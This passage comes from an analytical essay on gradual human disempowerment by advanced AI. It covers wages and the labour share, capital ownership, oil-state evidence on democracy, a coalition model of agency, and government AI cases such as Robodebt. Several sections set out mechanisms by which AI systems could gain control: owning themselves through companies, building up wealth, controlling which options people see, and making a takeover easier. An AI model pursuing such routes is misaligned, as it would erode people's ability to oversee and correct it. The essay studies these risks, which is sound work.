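where A is the value of what one unit of computing can produce. Hanson expected the price of computing to keep falling and to take wages with it. Restrepo expects A to settle at a constant level, because there is always something else useful for a computer to do. In his model, the reviewer's cap might stop falling at $5 an hour and stay there while the economy doubled again and again. Either way, her pay becomes a negligible part of total income.

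How soon that would happen depends on how much computing power there is. In Restrepo's model, the labour share can be no larger than workers' share of the world's total computing power, counting their brains as computers. He cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹. At the low estimate for the brain, four billion workers perform 4 × 10²⁵ operations per second, 40,000 times as many as all of today's computers.

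If AGI arrived tomorrow but needed as much computing as a brain to do a person's job, nearly all income could still go to workers. The world's computing power would have to double about 15 times before the upper limit on workers' share of income fell to 50%, and about 22 times before it fell to 1%. At one doubling every two years, that would take roughly 30 and 44 years. Software that needs much less computing than a brain would shorten both periods. Restrepo's result describes the economy's long-run outcome and gives little indication of whether today's workers would live to see it.

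Restrepo also argues that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, because otherwise some of them could set up a zone without AGI and work there as people used to. Wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model because it starts from a different economy. Restrepo's workers start with only their own skills, while Korinek and Suh's start with machines and buildings that make them more productive, and their pay falls to what they would earn without any. People in a zone without AGI would have to outbid AI-run companies for the land, tools and energy they needed. Restrepo accepts that his argument fails if other scarce resources matter, though he expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy.

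### Would people still have work?

One objection to this argument comes from the theory of comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still employs a secretary, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. Similarly, even if AI were better than people at everything, people might keep the jobs where its lead is smallest.

Restrepo replies that this depends on the kind of work. He calls work such as producing food and energy "bottleneck" work, because the economy can't keep growing unless this work expands too. If only people did one of these jobs, the amount done would stay fixed and hold back the rest of the economy, so automating it would be profitable. People might keep what he calls "supplementary" work, such as hospitality or live performance, which can stay the same size while the rest of the economy grows. But if that work paid more than the cost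 of the computing needed to replace it, someone would automate it. The secretary keeps her job because the surgeon can't make copies of herself, whereas AI systems can be copied. Comparative advantage is therefore a reason to expect that people would have some paid work, but it doesn't ensure that the pay would be good.

Another objection is that some tasks may be hard to automate. Moravec pointed out that seeing and moving, which people find easy, take machines a great deal of computing. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this to Restrepo's model by assuming that physical tasks take more computing to automate than mental ones. The labour share can then stay above zero even if computing power grows without limit. Workers would keep some influence as well as income, since the people who repair power lines could stop a data centre by going on strike.

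How long that lasts depends on how long robots remain expensive, and designing cheaper robots is mental work that AI could do. Millions of former office workers would also want the physical jobs, which would push their pay down. When Korinek and Suh allowed workers to differ in skill, they found that a shrinking group could earn more and more while automation devalued most workers' labour. A labour share of 20% could consist mainly of a few people's very high pay, so it would be a poor measure of how everyone else was doing.

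The third objection is that companies change slowly because they have contracts, old software and managers who don't trust the new tools. Slow adoption postpones the problem and also gives investment time to keep up. Korinek and Suh find that slowing automation could benefit workers substantially, though the economy would lose a growing amount of output.

Kulveit and colleagues give reasons to expect AI to spread faster than earlier machines did. A company can copy an AI system immediately, but needs years to train a person. Employers must also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for their staff, but face few equivalent costs for software. They add that people may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take. A student who decides against structural engineering in 2027 won't be reviewing drawings in 2035, even if the software works less well than expected. Human skill could therefore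 decline faster than AI improves.

### Living on capital

If wages fall, people might live on what they own, but their share of total wealth could shrink even as they get richer. A household that earns 5% a year on its wealth and spends 3% of it grows 2% richer each year, or about 22% richer over ten years. If total wealth grows by 20% a year, it will be more than six times as large by then, and the household's share will have fallen to about a fifth of what it was.

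The example leaves out who gained the wealth that the household lost. If it went to other families, the result would be extreme inequality among people. For humanity as a whole to lose influence, AI systems would have to control some of the wealth themselves.

The example also assumes that the household earns much less than the average investor. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument that this gap would disappear because everyone would have about equally good AI investment advisers and so earn the same return. Relative wealth would then stay as it was when AI took over. A household that earned 20% and still spent 3% would keep about 78% of its original share after ten years. Trammell and Patel expect the gap to last, with the most patient and sophisticated investors pulling further ahead. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) replies that the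 debate mixes up several separate questions, including how easily machines can replace workers and how quickly equipment wears out.

Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2018), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, modelled an economy in which only capitalists and skilled workers save, so other workers have no capital income to live on. They found that automation increased both growth and inequality across a wide range of assumptions about the labour market.

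Millidge (2024) argues in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that owners as a group would lose power to AI, even if people start out owning everything and nobody uses force. He compares them to the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. Aristocrats owned most of the capital and controlled politics, and industry needed huge investments, so they seemed likely to stay dominant. But within one or two centuries they had become minor figures.

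Part of his explanation is that the valuable kind of capital changed. Growth came from factories and railways, but landowners knew about farming. A modern investor could try to avoid this mistake by buying a share of everything, but index funds mostly hold companies that are already large. During very fast change, most of the growth may be in companies too new to be in the fund.

Millidge also argues that owners can never capture all the value their capital creates. A landlord who does not know how profitable a factory will be cannot charge the highest rent its owner would pay, so the factory owner keeps the difference. AI systems that traded on their own account could build up savings from such differences. If people lost 1% of their share of the economy to AI in each round of growth, their share would halve after 69 rounds. Millidge thinks people would actually lose their share much faster,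 since existing owners today probably capture less than half of new value.

This calculation assumes that value moves only from people to AI systems. But AI systems would also make bad investments, pay rent to human landowners and perhaps pay taxes. If 1% of their share returned to people in each round, the two shares would move towards half each and stay there. The argument holds only if the flow towards AI is consistently larger. That is plausible if AI systems are better at business, but it does not follow from growth alone.

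The economic claim also depends on AI systems being able to keep what they earn. In a reply to *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* on the forum LessWrong, one reader pointed out that the law does not recognise property rights for AI. An AI system might get around this by managing a company whose human owners never interfere. Kulveit and colleagues think some AI systems might in effect own themselves.

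Other readers argued about the aristocrats. One noted that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the families that survived, and pointed to the French royal family and the Qing dynasty. Both could be right, because a family can keep its fortune after its class has stopped ruling. Millidge expects most people to live in great comfort while this process lasts, so their disempowerment would be relative.

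A more serious weakness in the comparison is that the factory owners and workers who displaced the aristocracy had interests of their own, while software need not have any. One reader argued that if engineers could align AI without making it less competitive, people would probably keep most of their capital. It would be as if the aristocrats had owned a tenth of the wealth and a tenth of all industrialists had been devoted to making them richer.

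Millidge partly agrees. He sees little direct economic incentive to build AI systems that are independent of people, and he proposes preventing any that can copy themselves, trade and cover their own costs. A reader objected that companies will want AI that can pursue long-term goals, just as they want employees who can. That is probably true, but AI with long-term goals could still work for the company, as employees with such goals do.

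Redistribution could help people who own nothing. Restrepo suggests a universal income, or treating computing as a public resource and sharing the returns. Millidge thinks that people's political power would outlast their economic power, and that welfare states would pass on much of the surplus. Such payments would provide income without restoring people's power to strike.

Companies could prosper without selling much to ordinary people. Owners would still spend their dividends, as Moravec noted, and companies could sell to one another, as in the production web. This spending makes a permanent slump less likely, and in an interview with Patel, the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell discussed why a collapse in demand is unlikely. But it also weakens some people's hope that companies would look after the public because they need customers.

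### Work and pay in late 2026

By late 2026 the American labour share was at its lowest since the official series began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 52.8% for the second quarter in *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. It then put the third quarter at 53.0% and called that the lowest on record, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026), so it had presumably revised the second-quarter figure upwards. The average for the decade so far was about 55.6%, according to UA.News' *Labor's share of US output falls to record 52.8%*.

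The Commerce Department, using a different measure, put pay and benefits at 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 was on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income. The measures cover different things, so neither figure shows a fall from the 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite.

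Over the year to the third quarter, output per hour rose by 2.1% and hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, by 1.0%. The labour share tends to fall when pay lags behind output, whatever the cause. UA.News, relaying a report in *Fortune*, quotes an economist who blames automation and a shift of income towards capital. It also mentions record corporate profits and says tougher immigration policy has slowed the growth of the workforce. A fall of two or three percentage points in the labour share is far smaller than any fall in the models, and could have happened without AI.

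More companies are using AI, but the effect on their profits is less clear. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026), in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, reported that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months. McKinsey (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. So far, this fits the objection about slow adoption.

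The clearest sign of displacement is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find a similar gap across the workforce. If the gap among young workers lasts, it could matter more than its size suggests, because people learn to do senior jobs by doing junior ones. For example, a permit office that stops hiring trainees in 2026 will have fewer people who can check its software in 2040.

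### Who makes the decisions

All these figures measure who does the work and who gets paid for it, but they are little help in showing who decides what the work is for. A fund manager who approves every trade her software recommends still draws a salary, so her pay counts towards the labour share as before. Conversely, a restaurant owner who used AI and robots for all the cooking, ordering and accounts would lower the labour share, but she could still decide what kind of restaurant to run, which is the decision that matters most to her.

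Spending figures have the same limitation. Kulveit and colleagues expect businesses to let AI choose their staff, suppliers and investments, and consumers to rely on it for recommendations. If a household's AI agent buys its food, statisticians still record the purchase as consumer spending. But the household has less say in what shops stock, especially if AI agents choose differently from people. The language models in Laurito and colleagues' experiment did, preferring products whose descriptions a language model had written.

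People may lose control of companies before they lose ownership of them. Millidge points out that investors already have little control over managers, who know far more about the company and have more reason to pay attention. Somebody who owns a small part of a thousand companies cannot follow any of them closely. AI managers would be faster and harder to follow, so shareholders might keep collecting dividends from companies they could no longer direct.

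Anthropic has published one of the few measures that go beyond counting tasks. In September 2026 it reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The company's own models made the ratings, and people supervised the work. Leading a project is also different from deciding which projects to pursue. It would be more informative to know how often supervisors rejected or changed Claude's decisions and, if that was becoming rarer, whether the decisions were better or people had stopped checking.

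In a small trial in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, went further and put the AI system Claude in charge of a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Claude chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money. Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost about $15.

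In a second phase later that year, with newer models and better tools, the shop mostly stopped losing money, though customers could still talk the AI into bad deals. Models have improved a lot since, so the early losses are weak evidence of what AI could do in a shop today. People also kept the important decisions in the trial. Anthropic decided to open the shop, monitored its accounts and could close it at any time, but an owner with a thousand profitable shops would have much less reason to read the accounts.

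## The claim about states: taxes, force and administration

If companies stopped needing workers, citizens could still vote to tax the companies and share out the money, as Moravec proposed. That would help only if the state kept acting for its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues think that states do this partly because they depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials, and that AI could end all three kinds of dependence.

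The historical argument comes largely from the American sociologist Charles Tilly. In *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), he argued that representative government in Europe was an unintended result of rulers' efforts to win wars, which took money and men. Subjects hid their grain, fled or rebelled when rulers took what they wanted, so it was often easier to bargain. Rulers conceded parliaments, courts and eventually pensions in return for taxes and recruits. Charles I of England governed without Parliament for eleven years and recalled it in 1640, when he could not pay for a war against the Scots.

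Tilly had earlier compared this kind of state to a protection racket, so his argument doesn't rely on rulers being kind. He also described how the bargain was missing in many states that became independent after 1945. Foreign powers gave these states weapons and training, so their armies grew strong without having to exchange concessions with the people they ruled.

As in slave economies, rulers can depend on people without having to give them a say in government. Tsarist Russia taxed and conscripted its peasants for two centuries before it had an elected parliament, and the Soviet Union drafted millions of men who had no real vote.

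### What AI would change

Income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of the American federal government's revenue, and most of that comes from people's pay. A government that depends on taxing wages has a financial reason to keep people healthy, educated and employed, even though few workers today could stage a tax strike, since employers deduct the tax before paying them. If AI did most of the work, the government would tax profits or computing instead. Schools might then become an expense with no return to the treasury, and the taxpayers whose complaints mattered most would be a few owners of data centres.

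Soldiers and police can refuse orders. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, who commanded a Chinese army corps, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other commanders led their troops into the city. A single refusal achieves little, but a ruler has to worry that many people will refuse. Surveillance also takes labour. The East German secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informers for a population of 16 million. Software that can read everyone's messages would need far fewer people.

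Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers how this would affect a coup. A head of state might press for military AI that obeys him even when his orders are illegal. After he seized power, AI could replace workers who went on strike, and even the supporters who had helped him. Such a coup would be deliberate, so it isn't gradual disempowerment, but earlier automation for ordinary reasons would make it easier.

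The link between military service and political rights is less reliable than Swedish suffrage campaigners implied with their slogan "one man, one rifle, one vote". The United States ended conscription in 1973, and many European countries followed later, but none of them took the vote away from young men. Still, even a small professional army is made up of citizens, and no country has yet tried to run an army without them.

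Military AI is moving in that direction. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe command software that assigns tasks to drones and proposes targets to soldiers. They include gradual disempowerment among the risks arms control should address, and explain why a treaty would be hard to enforce. Under an earlier treaty on nuclear missiles, inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable instrument could show whether an officer had really considered the target the software proposed.

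The third thing the state depends on is its officials. A tax official can refuse to audit a minister's critic, and software that does what the minister wants removes this obstacle. But officials' influence protects the public only when they use it in the public's interest. For decades, registrars in the American South gave Black applicants much harder literacy tests than white ones, to keep them from voting. A program that tested everyone alike would have served those citizens better than the officials did.

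### Evidence from oil states

Some governments, called rentier states, already get much of their income from sources that need few workers, such as oil sales, and depend little on taxing their citizens. If Tilly was right, such states should be less democratic than others of similar wealth.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's government from 0 (most authoritarian) to 10 (most democratic) and estimated an equation of roughly this form:

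democracy = a + b₁ × oil + b₂ × minerals + b₃ × log of income + b₄ × Muslim share of population + b₅ × membership of the OECD + b₆ × democracy five years earlier + an effect for each year

The oil and minerals variables measure exports as a percentage of GDP, and the OECD is a group of mostly rich industrial countries. Ross used values from five years earlier for the variables on the right side of the equation, so that a change in government could not have caused them. He estimated b₁ at −0.035, which implies that a country as reliant on oil as Kuwait, where fuel exports were 46% of GDP, would score about 1.6 points lower than a similar country with no oil exports. Exports of other minerals had an effect of about the same size.

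Ross drew three explanations from earlier case studies. In what he calls the rentier effect, a government with oil money taxes people lightly, buys support and prevents independent groups from forming, so fewer people demand a say. In the repression effect, the government can afford more soldiers and police. In the modernisation effect, an economy built on oil does not create the educated, specialised workforce that can bargain with an elite. Some of the cases fit well, such as Jordan, where a fall in foreign aid and in money sent home by workers abroad led to more pressure for representation in the 1980s. But one Middle East specialist whom Ross quotes found little evidence that taxation there had ever led to demands for democracy, although heavy taxes had caused revolts.

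A bigger problem, which Ross reports in a footnote, is that oil no longer had a statistically significant effect when he let each country have its own fixed starting level, so that the estimate depended on changes within countries. Oil-rich countries might therefore be less democratic for some older reason, such as their history under colonial rule.

Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, designed their study around this problem, using data going back to 1800 to compare countries with their own past. They plotted the histories of 53 countries that relied on oil or other minerals. Democracy seemed to fall as resource income rose in eight of them, rose with resource income in 19, and showed no clear pattern in the other 26. They then ran statistical tests, including some that covered 163 countries and controlled for each country's fixed characteristics,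 and found no sign that resources harm democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and came to a different conclusion. One of their two criticisms is that plotting only the resource-rich countries leaves out the key comparison with countries that lack oil. Most oil states became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but states without oil became much more so.

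Their other criticism is that if oil harms democracy by making rulers rich, it should have begun to do so only around the 1970s. No country produced oil before 1860, and only four produced much of it as late as 1949. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies also kept most of the profit. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on it, and by one estimate their share of the profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

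The data fit this. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without significant oil did so more than twice as often as producers. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person as producers, the other countries became democracies five times as often. The effect also appeared in models that controlled for each country's fixed characteristics, where Ross's original result had failed.

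Their reply is convincing about the pooling of two very different periods, but the size of the effect is uncertain. If the change came in 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowers a country's democracy score by one point out of 100 over five years. If it came in 1984, the fall is 4.7 points. They also say they cannot prove that nationalisation was the cause. Something else around 1980 might have held the oil states back.

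Other studies have found mixed results. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, used three measures of democracy and found no robust long-run effect of oil income on any of them. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites work by the political scientist Thad Dunning, who found that Latin American dictatorships with oil were more likely to become democracies than those without it. Dunning's explanation is that oil money lets a government help the poor without taxing the rich, so the rich have less to fear from elections.

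Oil money has probably helped authoritarian governments survive since about 1980, though the effect is modest and varies a lot between regions.

### From oil to AI revenue

The finding about nationalisation may be the most useful for AI. Oil seems to have done little political harm while companies kept the profit, and more once governments took it. AI profits now go mostly to private companies. Treating computing as a public resource, which Restrepo suggested as a way to support people without work, would put the government in the same position as the oil states after the 1970s. The alternative is to leave the money with the companies, so this objection isn't decisive.

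The evidence is more reassuring for countries that are already democratic. Andersen and Ross cite studies in which oil income keeps dictatorships in power but has no average effect on democracies. Norway already had strong courts and parties when it found oil, and it stayed democratic. But Norway is a weak test, because most Norwegians still had jobs outside the oil industry and paid taxes, and the state still needed nurses and police officers.

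Every oil state still depends on people's work to some extent, so studies of oil states may understate what AI could do. Oil revenue can pay for a police force, but people still have to do the police work. The Shah's government also needed workers to run Iran's oil wells. In late 1978, strikes by those workers cut off most of its oil exports, and the Shah left the country a few weeks later. A state whose AI systems earned its money, policed its streets and ran its offices would not depend on workers in this way, and no country in Ross's data resembles it.

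Dunning's explanation for Latin America probably doesn't apply to AI. Oil revenue comes from a natural resource, so spending it on the poor costs the rich nothing. AI revenue would come from companies that rich people own, so they would have as much reason as ever to resist a government that wanted to redistribute it.

### A vote without effect

The emir of Kuwait suspended the country's elected parliament in May 2024 for up to four years. Doing this would hurt most governments, since elections make them look legitimate at home and abroad. A government that no longer depended on its people might therefore keep elections but have less reason to fear them.

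Voters choose politicians, politicians choose among policies, and officials carry those policies out. AI could weaken each of these links even if everyone keeps the right to vote. Voters may learn about candidates from systems that someone else controls. Politicians may not understand the policies well enough to reject what the software recommends, or may see only the policies it has proposed. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* reports a simulation in which formal rights to challenge decisions delay the point of no return from 15–20 years to 25–35 years. These figures follow from the model's starting assumptions.

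AI could also give voters more influence over what the state does. New ministers often complain that their departments ignore them. If AI officials carried out the law exactly as parliament wrote it, a change of government would change what the state did by the next day. Dubarle's governing machine of 1948 would work equally well for an elected cabinet or a tyrant. But officials built to obey the cabinet would also obey one that had decided not to hold the next election.

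### Counting who can decide

Alvin Moon and Benjamin Boudreaux, researchers at the American policy institute RAND, have tried to measure this kind of loss. Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn their members' preferences into decisions. Its central idea here is the decisive coalition. In the standard definition:

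a coalition C is decisive for x over y if the group chooses x over y whenever every member of C prefers x, whatever everyone else prefers.

A decisive coalition is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and who is in them. They describe three ways people can lose agency: people can be automated out of decisions, AI systems can become deciders, or AI systems can shape which options people choose from. Boudreaux, interviewed for RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), calls the last of these agenda control and considers it the subtlest, because people never learn which options were left out.

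In a five-person council committee that decides by majority, any three members can settle a question, so there are ten minimal decisive coalitions. The table gives the count for each route.

| | Minimal decisive coalitions | Members in each | Coalitions without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Five people vote** | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| **The council abolishes two seats** | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| **AI systems take two of the five seats** | 10 | 3 | 1 |
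| **Five people vote, but only on options an AI lists** | 10 | 4, counting the AI | 0 |

To illustrate the last row, suppose a five-member committee is deciding what to build on an empty site, and an AI system reduces the proposals to a shortlist of two. Three members prefer a school, then a data centre, then a car park. The other two prefer the data centre, then the school, then the car park. If the committee could choose from all three, the school would beat the data centre by three votes to two. But the AI shortlists only the data centre and the car park, perhaps because it scores proposals by expected tax revenue, so the committee unanimously chooses the data centre.

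The minutes would record a unanimous human decision for an option that most of the committee thought second-best. Counting by the committee's voting rule alone would still give ten coalitions of three people, as before. Counting over the whole procedure shows the loss, because no group of people, not even all five, can get the school built unless the AI lists it. The AI cannot force the committee to pick a particular option, but it can veto any option by leaving it off the list. Letting any member add an option would remove that veto, as long as members hear about the options from a source other than the AI.

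The model's end state is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. As a description of disempowerment by AI, this seems too broad, because a human dictator would also satisfy it. It also seems too narrow, because it leaves out a country run by five AI systems that decide by majority vote. People would have no say there, but there would be ten minimal coalitions (any three of the five systems) rather than one. The composition of the coalitions would show that they include no people, so it is probably a more useful measure than distance from the end state.

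Counting coalitions also misses people who could say no but have stopped doing so. Boudreaux recommends watching how often people override an AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. As with Claude's supervisors at Anthropic, a falling override rate could mean better recommendations or less checking. An office could tell which by inserting some wrong recommendations and counting how many its staff catch. Boudreaux says he writes down his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries that he will accept whatever it gives him.

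The interview gives two reasons besides the loss of skills why people might not get their agency back. AI systems in control would have to choose to return it, and removing those systems from thousands of decisions would be slow and expensive. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations test whether they could restore human decision-making, and that policymakers consider minimum levels of human participation for high-stakes decisions.

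### AI in government in 2025 and 2026

Governments have begun to use AI in all three of these ways, though people still hold the formal power nearly everywhere.

| Use | Function | Who signs | Who can override |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Albania's "minister", Diella** | Judging bids for public contracts | The prime minister is responsible for it | The government, in a way it did not explain |
| **Kazakhstan's state investment fund** | A vote on the board | The board | The other directors, and the state as owner |
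| **United Arab Emirates** | Drafting and updating laws, advising the cabinet | The cabinet and the president | The cabinet and the president |
| **US Department of Transportation** | Drafting regulations | The department's leaders | Staff, White House reviewers and the courts |
| **US Department of Veterans Affairs** | Marking contracts for cancellation | The department's officials | The department's officials |
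| **Scottish Government** | Sorting replies to a public consultation | Ministers | Officials who check the results |
| **Sweden's prime minister** | Second opinions on policy | The prime minister | The prime minister |

The Albanian case is the best known and probably the least informative. Diella began in early 2025 as an assistant on the government's website. In September the prime minister, Edi Rama, put it in his cabinet and said it would make public tenders free of corruption. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be people, so the president's decree made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. The government did not say how people would check Diella's decisions or be prevented from manipulating the system. In December, prosecutors had the head of the agency that built Diella placed under house arrest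 over allegations of rigged tenders. She has not been convicted on those allegations, but even an incorruptible virtual minister would depend on the people who maintain it.

Kazakhstan formally went further. In October 2025 its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, announced that an AI system called SKAI had joined its board with a vote. This is the clearest example so far of an AI system becoming a decision-maker. One vote among several directors changes little, but it decides the outcome when the human directors are evenly split.

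The United Arab Emirates announced in April 2025 that it would use AI to write laws and propose changes to existing ones, and expected this to make legislation 70% faster. In June it said that an AI system would join the cabinet as an advisory member from January 2026. The system would have no vote, so the number of people making decisions would not change. But a system that both proposed amendments and advised the cabinet on them would have much control over the agenda. The country is also a rentier state without competitive national elections, so its citizens already had little formal influence over legislation.

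ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini model and had already used AI on an unpublished aviation rule. The department's top lawyer told staff that it wanted rules that were good enough, not perfect. Reviewers and courts can still reject bad rules, but too many rules could overwhelm them, just as software-written applications could swamp a permit office.

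The software used at the Department of Veterans Affairs did its job badly. In early 2025 an engineer from the government's cost-cutting team wrote a program that used a language model to decide which contracts were "munchable", meaning the department could do without them. According to ProPublica, the program read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract and flagged more than 2,000 as munchable. It valued more than a thousand contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. The list directed reviewers, who were under pressure to cut, to those contracts first. Officials had the final say, and the department said they reviewed each contract, but by June it had cancelled at least two dozen from the list.

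The Scottish Government was more careful. In 2025 it used Consult, a British government tool, to group more than 2,000 replies to a consultation on cosmetic procedures. Officials also read the replies, and the tool's themes were almost the same as theirs. This was a good test, but repeating it every time would cancel the savings, which come from officials no longer reading the replies. Once they stop, nobody would notice if the tool began to leave out an unusual complaint.

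Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often asked AI tools for a second opinion. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, replied, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT." Prime ministers also take advice from unelected officials and friends, but those advisers differ from one another. If many leaders consulted the same two or three models, the same blind spot could affect policy in all their countries.

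### Robodebt

A state can also hand a function to a program that doesn't use AI. From 2015, Australia's welfare agency used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had supposedly been overpaid. Benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office had only yearly figures. The program divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

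For example, a woman who was unemployed for half the year and earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the other half made A$26,000. The program spread this evenly across the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights in which she had truthfully reported no income, and calculated that she owed money. The agency then told people in her position to prove otherwise, sometimes with payslips from years before. Staff had previously checked about 20,000 such cases a year by hand, while the automated scheme at its height started about 20,000 a week.

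The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from more than 430,000 people, and collected about A$750 million of it. Several people killed themselves after receiving demands, according to their families. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal". The government had by then agreed to refund the money and cancel the debts, and in 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

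The program did the division correctly, but officials had chosen a rule that their own department's lawyers had advised against in 2014. They could have switched the program off at any time in the next five years. A compliance officer, Colleen Taylor, warned her superiors that the debts were wrong, and in 2017 a member of the appeals tribunal ruled that the method had no legal basis. The agency neither appealed nor changed the method. Having human officials involved throughout was not enough to protect people.

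The scheme ended because people outside the agency could still work out what it had done. Recipients compared their letters online, journalists published their stories, and legal-aid lawyers took a test case to the Federal Court, where the government conceded in November 2019 that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. All of them could follow the calculation because it was a division by 26. A system that estimated each person's income from thousands of pieces of data might have made fewer mistakes, but recipients would have had much more trouble showing that a debt was wrong.

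## Would aligning every AI system be enough?

The trouble with the Robodebt program was that it did exactly what officials had asked it to do. Kulveit and colleagues claim that a whole society could have the same problem, and that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient to prevent disempowerment. If they are right, laboratories could solve intent alignment completely and people could still lose their influence over the economy and the state. Alignment methods would still be useful, since an economy full of software that deceives its owners would be even harder to steer.

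Christiano and Critch argued about much the same question in 2021. The 2025 paper raised it again, and several researchers responded that aligned systems would prevent the outcome the paper describes.

### What aligned advisers could do

Hardly anyone wants to end up powerless or hungry, so an aligned AI system should help its user avoid that. Suppose a company owner asks her system what will happen if every firm goes on automating. It forecasts honestly that people will lose control of the economy. She asks what she can do, and it drafts an agreement with her competitors, helps negotiate it and watches for cheating. If jobs disappear anyway, the finance ministry's system works out a fair tax and pays the money to those who need it. On this view, if people end up with a future they hate, their AI systems must have failed to warn or help them, and so weren't aligned.

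In the LessWrong discussion of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that gradual disempowerment was plausible if engineers could align each system with its designers' intentions without making it much more expensive or less capable. This condition matters because, as Vinge pointed out, competition favours unsafe machines if safety makes them less capable.

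In the same discussion, another researcher, Fabien Roger, asked how the shareholders would have lost their purchasing power. He argued that few shareholders know what their companies are doing today, but the companies mostly serve them, and that a rich shareholder who wanted to fill the world with happy lizards could probably do it. He also asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that everyone was starving while the country built gold statues to AI gods. Roger wanted one story in which every step was believable and power ended up with AI systems rather than with shareholders, dictators or corrupt politicians.

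Raymond Douglas, who co-wrote the paper, agreed with much of this. He conceded that the paper contains little about how gradual disempowerment relates to an AI takeover, and said he cared about gradual disempowerment partly because it makes a takeover more likely, as races between developers do. Roger's doubts rested on three conditions he expected to last, including that there would be no hot global war and that AI systems would not get strong rights. Douglas thought serious disempowerment could happen without any of the conditions failing completely, and that the one about AI rights would start to fail first. He did not provide the story Roger had asked for. Critch's production web is still the most detailed attempt at one, and its ending depends on many boards ignoring honest warnings.

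But boards and officials do ignore honest warnings, as Robodebt's officials did for years. Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, gave a reason to expect them to ignore warnings from AI advisers too. Under what he called a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", a system that satisfies people's preferences won't give them wisdom they lack.

Byrnes argues that people want things that conflict. The planning director wants permits issued quickly and also wants staff who can read a drawing, but she can't have both. Her choice could depend on which consequence her adviser makes vivid to her. If she chooses speed and regrets it fifteen years later, her regret doesn't show that the system ignored her preferences, because no system could have followed all of them. This weakens the argument that a bad outcome proves misalignment.

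Developers could respond by building advisers that give more weight to what people would want after careful thought. Byrnes was torn. This would add wisdom, but the wisdom would come from the developers, and people who weren't yet wise would decide whether to buy the product. A system that set out to make its users wiser would also be steering them. Kulveit replied that extrapolating a person's conflicting values far enough might lead almost anywhere. Nobody had a good answer to this, Kulveit said, although the extrapolations of existing AI systems had sometimes seemed surprisingly sane. Another participant thought people could simply order their systems not to extrapolate to any conclusion that involved torturing or killing them. That would rule out the worst results, but it wouldn't help with the permit office, where the software harms nobody.

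Perhaps only some people need to take their advisers' warnings seriously. One participant adapted an argument of Christiano's about how much influence people would lose if they cared less about the future than AI systems did. Suppose unaligned AI systems start with 1% of the world's resources and spend all of it on gaining future influence, while people spend a tenth of their 99% on the same goal. The AI systems would then get about 9% of the influence over the future, but this would be a one-time loss for people. Similarly, if only 1% of people took the warnings seriously, the human share might fall a hundredfold without reaching zero, and those people could help the others. The other 99% would then depend on the goodwill of a small minority, which is close to the outcome the argument was supposed to rule out.

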